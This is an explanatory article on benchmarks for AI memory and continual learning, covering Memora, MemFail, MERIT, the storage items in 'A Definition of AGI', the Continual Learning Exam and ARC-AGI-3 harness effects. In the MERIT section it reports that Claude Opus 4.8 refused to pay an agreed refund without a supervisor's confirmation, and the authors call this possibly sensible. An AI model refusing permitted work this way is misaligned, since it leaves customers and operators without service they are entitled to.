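Even without bugs, the published scores measure different things. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) leaves out the adversarial questions, while Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit list all 1,986. *ATANT v1.1* describes a group of 282 questions as needing a single fact, but *AMA* describes the group of that size as combining several facts. According to *Synthius-Mem*, Mem0 tells its grader to be generous, a rival called Hippocampus uses a five-point scale, and another called ENGRAM hasn't published its grading prompt.

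Penfield adds that each developer uses its own prompt to generate answers, and calculates that in 56 percent of comparisons between systems on a single type of question, the difference is indistinguishable from noise. LoCoMo has only 96 general-knowledge questions, so one lucky answer raises a system's score on them by about a percentage point. A gap of a few points between two companies' own figures is therefore very weak evidence that one product is better. To compare products, a tester would have to run them all with the same answering model, questions and grader, alongside a full-context baseline.

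### Penalising outdated memories

Most questions on either test require the system to keep track of little. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, calculate that 94 percent of LoCoMo questions and 85 percent of LongMemEval questions depend on no more than two earlier sessions. LoCoMo has no facts that later change, and LongMemEval's changing facts involve only two sessions.

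The Memora benchmark simulates ten users over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly version has nearly 2,000 sessions per user, and about 37 percent of the changes to what a system should remember are updates or deletions. Some questions require the system to recall information, others to reason from it (such as working out what is left of a budget), and others to recommend something that suits the user's current tastes.

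Each question comes with a list of facts that the answer must include and a list of outdated ones that it must leave out. Uddin and colleagues combine them in a score called *forgetting-aware memory accuracy*:

score = max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *F*)), where λ = *n*<sub>outdated</sub> / (*n*<sub>current</sub> + *n*<sub>outdated</sub>).

*P* is the share of current facts that the answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and *n* is the number of facts on each list. Suppose there are three current facts and one outdated one. An answer that includes all four has *P* = 1, *F* = 0 and λ = 1/4, so it scores 0.75. It would get full marks on a test that counted only the current facts. An answer that mentions none of the facts scores 0, even though it leaves out the outdated one.

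| Score out of 100, weekly → quarterly | Recall | Recommendation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with the history in its context window | 25 → 23 | 55 → 53 | 5 → 1 |
| LangMem (memory system) | 71 → 39 | 49 → 34 | 30 → 11 |
| MemoBase (memory system) | 44 → 15 | 69 → 46 | 18 → 1 |

The memory systems all used GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model than GPT-5.2, so LangMem's large lead in recall can't be due to the model. Truncation may explain some of the lead, because GPT-5.2 was given only as much of each history as fit in its context window, and the longer histories did not fit. Its scores are a full-context baseline only for the histories that fit completely.

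Models without a memory system lost fewer points for using outdated facts in the quarterly version than in the weekly one. Uddin and colleagues explain that the outdated facts were more often outside the context window, along with current ones, and that the models had not got better at forgetting. The penalty grew for the memory systems because they kept old facts and went on using them. A system can thus avoid mentioning an outdated fact either because it has registered the change or because it never received the fact. Testers can distinguish these cases only by using the questions about current facts.

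The penalty also changed the ranking. In the monthly version, MemoryOS and A-Mem scored higher than a system called Nemori when only current facts counted. With the penalty, Nemori scored higher than both because it used fewer outdated facts.

Memora's rules don't stop a model with a large enough context window from rereading everything, but none of the four models Uddin and colleagues tested came close to passing that way, even on the weekly version.

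### Finding where a memory was lost

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines the contents of the memory system to find out why an answer was wrong. A model grader first checks whether the external store contains any trace of the necessary fact. If there is none, the system failed to store it. If there is a trace but an essential detail is missing, the error happened when the system summarised the conversation. If the complete fact is there but the search didn't return it, the error is in retrieval. If the answering model received the fact and still got the answer wrong, the error is in that model rather than the memory system.

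For example, in one text, a character named Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The test question is whether he will start one at 5 out of 10. The saved notes included that Thorne builds automatons and charts his motivation, but not the threshold. The model answered that he probably wouldn't start a full new build, which is nearly right. A generous grader might have accepted this answer, but checking the notes reveals that the threshold was lost.

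Garg and colleagues built tasks that make each kind of error likely. One gives the system several compatible preferences, such as three kinds of hat the user likes for different weather, and tests whether it can recall them all for one question. Another spreads a chain of facts across separate conversations, so the system has to find every fact in the chain.

The study tested four memory systems. StructMem, which saves information as a network of linked facts, did well on chains and conditions but very badly on lists of preferences. Mem0 showed the opposite pattern, and on long texts it often failed to store some of the details. Giving the systems a stronger model for their internal work generally did not help. Retrieving more memories helped mainly where retrieval had been the problem.

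A baseline that saved every conversation word for word could not make storage or summary errors. It often beat at least one of the four systems, but almost never all of them, because it was worse at finding the right passages. An average score would hide this trade-off, so a developer who saw only that score would not know which part of the product to fix.

The grader's diagnoses matched human ones 98.4 percent of the time on a sample. The grader needs access to what the system has saved, which a company might not give to outsiders.

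A model with a long context window could probably pass MemFail without a memory system. The entries are short, and all five datasets together come to roughly 76,000 tokens, less than a single LongMemEval history. This matters less for MemFail than for LongMemEval, because Garg and colleagues wanted to locate faults in memory systems rather than show that a memory system is necessary.

### Acting on what was said earlier

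Answering a question about a conversation is different from acting on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents MERIT, a test that gives models tools for customer support, running computer systems, and personal assistance. For example, a customer might agree on a partial refund in one session and change the amount in a later one. In a third session, the model has to pay the new amount without being told it again. A program checks whether the right refund appears in the database, so scoring doesn't require interpreting an answer key or having a model grade the result.

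This check had a loophole in early runs, when some models paid the refund as soon as the customer mentioned it. The later task then counted as a success because the refund was already in the database, although the model had remembered nothing. Mishra and Mishra now count a task only if the model completes it during the session that tests it. They also check automatically that the necessary fact is not available anywhere else in that session.

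The no-memory baseline confirms that these precautions work. In the first experiments, models without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions, but 83 to 100 percent of those that didn't. The next table shows the results of three models, in three areas of work, on tasks in which the fact had changed.

| What the model has from earlier sessions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
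| Nothing | 0–5% |
| Full transcripts | 100% |
| A summary, rewritten after each session | 80–100% |
| A list of facts, overwritten when they change | 70–100% |
| Passages found by a search for similar meaning | 30–95% |

The search did worst because it returned old and new values together, with nothing to show which was current. Rewriting a summary or overwriting a fact removes the old value. Scores with the search also varied widely between runs. One model completed 45, 90 and 75 percent of the customer-support tasks in three repetitions, so a company that ran the test once could honestly report any of those figures.

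Even when a system finds the right value, the model may not use it. In earlier experiments, the search returned the current value in 55 tasks, but the model used it in only 30 of them. A question-and-answer test might well have counted all 55 as successful recall. The true number of failures is probably a little lower than 25, because the software that traced the values sometimes missed a value that the model had reformatted.

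Claude Opus 4.8 failed for a different reason. With full transcripts, it completed only 75 percent of the customer-support tasks in which the amount had changed. When it failed, it quoted the right refund but refused to pay it without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only source for the amount was its own messages repeating the customer's claim. Mishra and Mishra think this may be sensible, since a fraudster could also talk a refund upwards over several sessions. The model evidently remembered the amount, but anyone who saw only the score would have taken its refusals for memory failures. This result comes from a single check of 50 sessions.

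A model with a long context window can pass most of MERIT, because each task depends on only a few short sessions. But on customer-support tasks that required several facts at once, one model completed only 60 percent, even with full transcripts containing every fact in its context window. On the easiest customer-support tasks, a session with full transcripts also cost about twice as much as one with the list of facts.

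### Histories too long to reread

The most direct way to stop a model from rereading everything is to make the history longer than its context window. The larger version of LongMemEval, at 1.5 million tokens, is already too long for a one-million-token window. According to Mishra and Mishra, BEAM, which Tavakoli and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the conversations to 10 million tokens. That is nearly 90 times the length of LongMemEval's standard history and ten times what a million-token window can hold.

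Even with longer conversations, a tester still needs a correct answer key, a strict grader and a no-memory baseline, because BEAM also asks questions about conversations. Length also does not exclude every system that rereads the history. Software could feed the history to a model in ten parts, have it take notes on each, and answer from the notes. That software would no longer be using the context window alone, because the notes are an external store.

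## Long-term storage in "A Definition of AGI"

A memory product can pass most tests built on old conversations by saving notes and looking them up. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, in which an AI must recall something in a new session with its tools switched off. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated person. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist known for his work on the theory of human abilities that the definition uses.

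That theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll after three psychologists, comes from more than a century of statistical analysis of test results. People who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others, and psychologists infer that those tests draw on a common ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten broad abilities, such as mathematics and visual processing, and made each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Three of the abilities concern memory.

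| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term storage | Learning and keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term retrieval | Producing stored knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |

GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for working memory, but it got both of the points for text. It got neither of the two points for sound, one of four for images and video, and one of two for combining the senses. The text items are easy for a language model. In one, the model is given the list "Apple, 9, Truck, 3, Lamp, 6" and has to say which number came after "Truck", which it can read off its context window.

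In retrieval, six points are for fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, and GPT-5 got four of them. The other four are for not making things up, for example when a tester asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. To earn these, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without searching the internet. GPT-5 did so on more than 30 percent, according to Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. (Adam Khoja is also an author of the definition.)

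People can retrieve only what they have stored, and the original theory treats storage and retrieval as parts of one broad ability. But GPT-5 can score 4 for retrieval and 0 for storage because the knowledge it retrieves came from training.

### What a zero for storage means

The ten storage points are divided among three kinds of memory.

| Kind of memory | Points | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | 4 | Naming people from their faces or voices (2); following a user's preferences without a reminder (1); carrying out a procedure when told its name (1) |
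| Meaningful | 3 | The gist of a 3,000-word story (1); the plot of a film (1); which of two topics the user raised first (1) |
| Verbatim | 3 | A phone number (1); a set of 10 to 20 words (1); a diagram (1) |

A tester might show the AI a photograph and ask for the name of someone it "met" yesterday, or ask it to format a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. The questions must come in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. Most items also require a delay, given as either 48 hours' or a week's "worth of experiences". An idle model has no experiences, so the tester would have to fill the delay with other material, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how much.

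A chatbot with fixed weights can pass under these rules only by luck. The new session clears its context window, the ban on tools cuts it off from any external store, and its weights haven't changed. The test therefore gives a no-memory baseline for any such model, and GPT-5's zero could have been predicted from its design. The score describes that design fairly but doesn't measure how much GPT-5 forgets. Hendrycks and colleagues report no results for individual storage items.

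Despite the zero, ChatGPT may still remember things about a user, because many chat products save notes about their users. The rules don't explicitly cover these notes. If a tester counted them as part of the product and left the feature on, the chatbot might well produce the phone number and earn a point. Hendrycks and colleagues want anyone to be able to apply the definition by hand, and accept that graders will give different scores.

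Future systems could also score zero because the pass mark is high. To get the point for the word list, an AI must recall at least 90 percent of the words, and at least 90 percent of the words it gives must be on the list. An AI that recalled 16 out of 20 words two days later would not get the point, even though it had stored most of the list.

### Adding up the scores

A system with no long-term storage would still score 90 if it were perfect at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would have a kind of "amnesia" and recommend reporting all ten scores rather than just the total.

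Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight. He argues that a system that retains nothing can't build on its experience, however fast it is, while a slow system can still learn. He proposes weights based mainly on how closely each ability is tied to general intelligence in people. His illustrative weights include 14 percent for reasoning, 13 percent for mathematics, 6 percent for processing speed and 7 percent for long-term storage. They raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64, but they give long-term storage, the ability it lacks, less weight than before, although his argument calls for more.

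His other complaint is that a single test can't distinguish a lasting ability from a temporary one. This criticism is reasonable for the definition as a whole, but less so for the storage items, which already require a delay and a new session. He suggests a separate index for whether an AI still knows what a tester taught it, across sessions and without outside support. That would at least keep the result from being hidden in a total score.

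*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same results so that strengths can't make up for weaknesses. Its scores for GPT-5's retrieval are 67 percent for fluency and 0 for avoiding made-up answers. The ordinary average is 33.5, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is practically zero. However, a plain geometric mean of all ten abilities would be zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, which would hide a good deal of progress.

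These papers rework the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 and don't test newer models. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues also still listed only those two. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. He didn't specify a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the definition, disputed the claim, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* notes that he now argues from a different list of requirements, which he drew up for a bet.

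### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term *capability contortions* for cases where an AI system relies on a strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is a large context window used in place of long-term storage, as when a programmer pastes in an entire codebase because the model can't remember it from yesterday. They say this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated material.

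The cost argument is sound for systems that reread everything. Suppose Ruth and her chatbot add 5,000 tokens to their history every day, and the model rereads the whole history for each of her ten daily messages. It would process about 23 million tokens in the first 30 days and 92 million in the first 60, so doubling the time roughly quadruples the total. A discount for recently processed text lowers the bill but doesn't change this pattern. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) raises the same objection to memory systems that put their entire log into the context window at every turn, whether or not the question requires it. But it also describes a product, Supermemory, that supplies only a few hundred tokens per question. Cost is therefore a much weaker objection to saved notes than to rereading everything.

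The evidence for overload has become weaker. Shang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *AI-native Memory*, tested OpenAI's models on the real histories of eight users and found that answers got worse as the text grew longer and the questions required more steps of reasoning. They called finding information and reasoning about it at once "nearly impossible". They work for Mindverse, whose product organises users' memories, so they had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Newer models manage it fairly often. GPT-5 mini answered 82 percent of LongMemEval's questions from the full history, and full transcripts were the most reliable record in Mishra and Mishra's tests. But GPT-5.2 did badly on Memora, where many facts change, even with only a week of history.

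Whether a context window can hold weeks of material depends on how much material there is. Someone who listened to speech for 16 hours a day at 150 words a minute would hear 288,000 words in two days and about a million in a week. That is very roughly 380,000 and 1.3 million tokens, so a million-token window could hold two days of speech but not a week, even without images. Ruth's chats, at 5,000 tokens a day, would take 200 days to fill the same window. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the window is too small for an assistant that hears and sees everything its owner does, but many chatbot users produce far less material.

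Their second example is the use of search in place of accurate recall. A model can avoid a mistake about Napoleon's campaigns by looking them up, without knowing any more about Napoleon. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search also hides the lack of a memory for private events, such as what a user told a chatbot yesterday, which the internet doesn't record. They acknowledge that developers can adapt search to private documents, but consider this a poor substitute for a memory that learns.

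Models still seem to need the help. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis was 51 percent, down from 92 percent. The test isn't SimpleQA, so the figure can't be compared directly with the definition's 5 percent limit, but it is far from reliable recall.

### Whether a notebook counts

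The word "contortion" implies that saved text is a workaround and not real memory. Reynolds writes that if a model answers well with a database and badly without it, the score "was measuring the database, not the model". According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares current models to a series of children who each try to play a saxophone piece once, then leave written notes for the next child. None of the children will become a musician, however good the notes get. On this view, an AI learns from an experience only if the experience changes the model itself.

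The best-known argument for the other side comes from "The Extended Mind" (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, because the notebook does for him what biological memory does for her. In their view, if the address would count as a memory when stored in his head, it should also count when stored in the notebook.

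Clark and Chalmers don't think every written record qualifies. Otto's notebook does because he always has it with him, rarely acts without consulting it, can easily find what he needs in it, and trusts it automatically. They add, less confidently, that he must have accepted the information in the past and that it must be in the notebook for that reason. An encyclopedia he happens to own would fail several of these conditions.

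The philosopher Robert Rupert objected in 2004 that a notebook and a human memory behave differently in detail. People who have learned a list of word pairs find it harder to learn new partners for the same words, because the old ones interfere. People also remember words better if they came up with the words themselves. Otto's notebook shows neither effect, so psychologists who studied memory would have little reason to group it with Inga's memory. A defender of Clark and Chalmers can reply that these effects are incidental, since a person whose memory lacked them would still remember where the museum was.

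Suppose a chatbot saves text notes, and a tester gives it all the storage items in a new session. It follows Ruth's preferences, carries out the procedure, and correctly answers questions about the story, the order of topics, the phone number and the word list. Its notes don't help it with the faces and voices, the film or the diagram. The same answers get 0 points if only changes to the model count, and six of the ten points if the notes count as its memory. Those six points would raise the score of a system otherwise identical to GPT-5 from 57 to 63.

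Some real products would only partly meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Claude Code automatically loads the start of its saved notes, so a fact near the top is always available, but one on line 201 is more like a fact in a book on Otto's shelf. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't always rely on its own record. In Mishra and Mishra's tests, for example, it refused to pay the agreed refund. And if a programmer forges an earlier reply, the record contains something the model never accepted, whereas Otto accepted the museum's address before he wrote it down.

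Rupert's objection is harder to apply. Wang and Sun found that old values in a model's context window interfere with newer ones, so a chatbot that reads its notes may show something like the interference in human memory, which Otto's notebook lacks. A model that learned by changing its weights, meanwhile, might make mistakes very unlike human ones, but few people would conclude that it had learned nothing.

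The boundary between the model and its notes is also less clear than the dispute suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that long-term storage could be a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the rest of the model. Shang and colleagues want every user to have a personal neural network that holds her memories. A company could keep either one as a file on a server and load it when Ruth signs in, much as it now loads her notes. But an adapter would change how the model processes everything, while notes only give it more text to process.

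This matters for skills, which was Patel's point, but much less for facts. Most of the definition's storage items are facts that a good notebook could hold, so the test is hard more because it bans tools than because of its questions. Someone who wants to know whether Ruth can rely on her chatbot should leave the notes on and give it the six points. The zero is more relevant to whether an AI could get better at a job over several months, but testing that would require tasks in which practice helps and written advice does not.

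Forrester, a consultancy, credits Astra with "self-learning" because the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in a test called ARC-AGI-3, even though what it learned "dies with the run". "A Definition of AGI" gives no storage points for learning that ends with the session. Astra's score also depended partly on the harness, the software that runs the model. It scored 99.9 percent when the harness kept its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7 percent when it didn't, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

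### Weights that change with use

As of October 2026, none of the leading chatbots appears to update its weights from an individual user's conversations. Companies do train new versions on user data, but slowly, and on data pooled from a very large number of people. Some narrower products are updated faster. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described in 2025 how it trains its autocomplete model on the suggestions that programmers accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. This training improves the model's suggestions for everyone but isn't aimed at retaining details such as one programmer's phone number, so the model would probably still score zero for storage.

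Developers have been considering more direct methods for some time. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested in August 2025 that a model's weights could change even while it reads its context. They expect long-term storage to require a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024, but think ordinary engineering should be enough for the other abilities. *Continual Learning*, a blog post responding to the definition, is less optimistic and argues that the missing ability makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive.

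Khoja still gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would have to lose fewer than five points in total, so it would need more than half of the storage points even with full marks on everything else. In a later comment on the Khoja and Hiscott essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

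## Learning measured by improvement across tasks

Getting better at a job takes more than storing facts. Suppose Ruth has her chatbot write invoices. The first three contain mistakes, which she corrects, and the next ten are right. The chatbot seems to have learned from her corrections, though perhaps only the first three customers had complicated contracts.

An operational definition of learning has to rule this out. A system has learned if it performs better *because of* earlier experience, so a tester needs to compare it with an identical system that lacks that experience. For example, a second copy of the chatbot that has never seen Ruth's corrections could write the same ten invoices. If it also gets them all right, the corrections made no difference.

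The tester still has to decide what counts as "experience", which could be the system's own attempts, Ruth's corrections, or a manual that she gives it to read. The tester also has to decide whether the improvement must last until the next invoice or until next year, and whether it must transfer to new tasks, such as writing reminders to customers who pay late. A chatbot that copies an old invoice whenever a customer repeats an order has improved at invoices, but it would be no better at reminders.

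### What survives a new session

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe learning with a single formula:

(θ<sub>n+1</sub>, s<sub>n+1</sub>) = U<sub>n</sub>(θ<sub>n</sub>, s<sub>n</sub>, e<sub>n</sub>).

θ stands for the model's weights, *s* for whatever the harness keeps outside them, and *e* for new experience. *U* is the procedure that uses *e* to change θ or *s*. Retraining the model changes θ. If the chatbot saves the note "Ruth wants the tax on a separate line", *s* changes but θ doesn't. Both kinds of change carry over to a new session.

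Ruth's corrections can also help while they are only in the current conversation. This is *in-context learning*, improvement at a task from examples or feedback in the context window, with no change to the weights. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls it "ephemeral and memoryless", since a new session clears the context window.

Testing the chatbot in a new session, once with its saved notes and once without them, can show where an improvement comes from. But if it does well without the notes, its weights haven't necessarily changed, because it may have been able to do the task all along.

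### The Continual Learning Exam

The exam tests whether an *agent* (a model whose harness lets it act through software tools) gets better at professional work with experience. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 jobs. Each task is a sequence of five assignments, called levels, within one job.

In one ladder, a company makes chips with an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes in newer versions that affect the company. It then uses the list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers who own the affected chips.

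Every system works through the ladders in the same order. The weights stay fixed, but the harness may carry notes and reusable procedures from one ladder to the next. Files and records the agent creates last only until the end of the ladder. To reach the next level, the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items. A separate AI system grades the work, and levels the agent never reaches count as failures.

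Zhao and colleagues ran the whole exam twice. In Trial 1, agents got one attempt at each level. In Trial 2, an agent that failed was told which category of requirement it had missed and could try once more.

| Harness and model | Levels passed, Trial 1 | Levels passed, Trial 2 | Ladders finished, Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
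| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The study covered 17 combinations of four harnesses and eleven models. Sixteen did better in Trial 2, and the median gain across all 17 was 5.3 percentage points. But an agent can pass on its second attempt without keeping anything for later, either because the feedback helped it fix that one piece of work or because it was luckier. A second attempt without feedback would show how much luck contributes.

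Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two trials don't isolate learning across tasks, and say that doing so would require a matched run that resets the harness before each ladder. Without that run, all of Opus 5's 47.7 percent could come from skills it had before the exam started.

A low score is also weak evidence that an agent cannot learn. In Trial 2, the median combination failed the first level of 37.5 percent of ladders, and those ladders ended before the agent could apply anything from one level to the next. An agent that learns quickly but knows little accounting would therefore do badly on the accounting ladders.

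The levels also get harder. The average checklist grows from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. An agent that got each item right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass 56 percent of the first levels (0.97<sup>19</sup>) but only 32 percent of the fifth (0.97<sup>37</sup>). It would need to learn a good deal just to keep its pass rate from falling.

An agent's pass rate can rise from level to level even if it learns nothing. In Trial 1, the median combination passed 50 percent of the second levels and 75 percent of the fifth levels it reached. Zhao and colleagues caution that an agent reaches level 5 only in ladders where it has already passed four times, and those tend to be ladders that suit it. Suppose an agent never learns, and passes 90 percent of levels in half of the ladders and 30 percent in the other half. It passes 60 percent of first levels, but 75 percent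 of the second levels it reaches and 84 percent of the third, because it fails early in most of the ladders it is bad at.

Chance and grading errors can also affect the scores. OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 68 levels in Trial 1 but 60 in Trial 2, despite having more attempts. It may have saved bad advice, but a difference of this size could also be ordinary variation between runs. The grader agreed with people on 96.9 percent of checklist items. If its disagreements fell at random, more than half of all 27-item submissions would contain at least one. Many of these disagreements would not change the result, but a good submission fails if the grader wrongly fails a single item.

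The harness made a large difference. Six models ran with both harnesses, and in Trial 2 they passed an average of 28 percent of levels with Hermes-Agent and 17 percent with OpenClaw. The weights were the same, so the harness must be responsible. However, a harness can help without improving memory, by giving clearer instructions or letting the model work for longer, and Hermes-Agent used 1.9 times as many tokens as OpenClaw.

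### Separating learning from easier tasks

A score can rise without any learning if the later tasks are easier. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 percent of simple invoices right and 20 percent of complicated ones. Of the first 50 invoices, 10 are simple and 40 complicated. Of the next 50, 40 are simple and 10 complicated. The chatbot's score rises from 32 to 68 percent, even though it is no better at either kind of invoice.

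| Correct invoices (invented example) | First 50 | Next 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original order, notes wiped after each invoice | 16 | 34 |
| Random order, notes wiped after each invoice | 25 | 25 |
| Original order, notes kept | 17 | 39 |

In the top row, the chatbot starts every invoice from scratch, so it cannot learn anything. Its score still more than doubles, from 16 (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2) to 34 (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2), because the second half has more of the easier invoices. Shuffling the invoices puts about 25 of each kind in each half, and the rise disappears.

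With notes, the chatbot goes from 17 invoices in the first half to 39 in the second. Compared with the top row, the notes added one invoice in the first half and five in the second. Without that comparison, a developer might credit the notes with all 22 extra invoices.

Wiping the notes is therefore the most important control, and Mishra and Mishra included a similar no-memory run in MERIT. Wiping the notes may not be enough in the Continual Learning Exam, because 88 of its 120 ladders refer to files from earlier levels, which the agent could still open. Zhao and colleagues' software can start an agent at any level with the necessary files already prepared. A tester could therefore compare an agent that starts at level 4 with one that has worked through levels 1 to 3 and gets the same prepared files. Any difference would come from what the second agent kept besides the files.

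Another control is to replace the notes with equally long notes from unrelated work, such as booking flights. If Ruth's chatbot improves just as much, her corrections didn't cause the improvement. The unrelated notes might contain general advice, such as "check the total before sending", or their presence might prompt the model to work more carefully. Applying general advice to new work is still a kind of learning, though not about Ruth's invoices.

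When every system gets the tasks in the same order, the systems can be compared fairly with each other, but one that does better on the last 60 ladders than on the first 60 may just have reached easier ones. A tester can address this by shuffling the ladders, but not the levels within a ladder, since later levels build on earlier ones.

Finally, the tester can use rules that were not in the training data. Ruth could invent a numbering scheme in which the last digit of each invoice number depends on the length of the customer's name. A chatbot that follows the scheme after a few corrections must have got it from her. According to Zhao and colleagues, the expert-written tasks in CL-bench, another test from 2026, similarly provide new rules, procedures or data in the context window for the model to apply. CL-bench tests in-context learning, whereas the exam requires an agent to carry what it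 has learned into later assignments.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the test whose unfamiliar games led Forrester to credit Astra with "self-learning". Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The first level is easy, and players sometimes win it by accident. Later levels require players to combine what they discovered earlier.

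If a typical successful human completes a level in *h* actions and an AI completes it in *a*, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, capped slightly above 1. An AI scores 1 percent if it takes 100 actions where the human takes 10. Thinking doesn't count as an action.

In a game with five levels, the levels are weighted 1 to 5. Suppose an AI matches the human on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth, which earns it a quarter of that level's credit, and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 percent. The weighting favours players who use what they have learned, since the last two levels are worth 60 percent of the total.

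Here, the player's own moves are the experience in the definition of learning. The improvement has to carry over to later levels of the same game but doesn't have to last after the game ends.

The designers took several precautions against prior knowledge. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys. Most are private, and the designers checked whether one short program could solve two games, which would mean they were too alike. They had reason to be careful, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had apparently been trained on a lot of material from an earlier ARC test. When they tested the model on it, its reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matched the test's own colour code even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

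A company could still train a model on thousands of similar games without seeing the private ones. The model would begin with useful habits, though it would still have to discover the rules of each new game. To measure how much it learns while playing, a tester could start one copy of the model at level 5 and another at level 1. If both needed the same number of actions to complete level 5, playing the earlier levels would not have helped the second copy.

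When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one set-up Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and 52 percent fewer on average. Greg Kamradt, the head of ARC Prize, praised its efficiency at learning new games in a statement that OpenAI published with the model.

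### The model, the harness, or both

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The *Standard harness* is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects during a game. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses *compaction*, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

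| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores most people quote, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Small differences within the right-hand column mean little, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to base each score on a single run.

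The bottom row is the most surprising. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter. As The Next Web pointed out, that is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. If "none" means that the model wrote no private reasoning, the harness had none to preserve, so most of the gain in that row must come from how the harness handles the history of the game.

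OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to keep working out the game again. Retaining the reasoning and adding compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

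| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (private games, maximum effort) | 62.7% | 98.6% |

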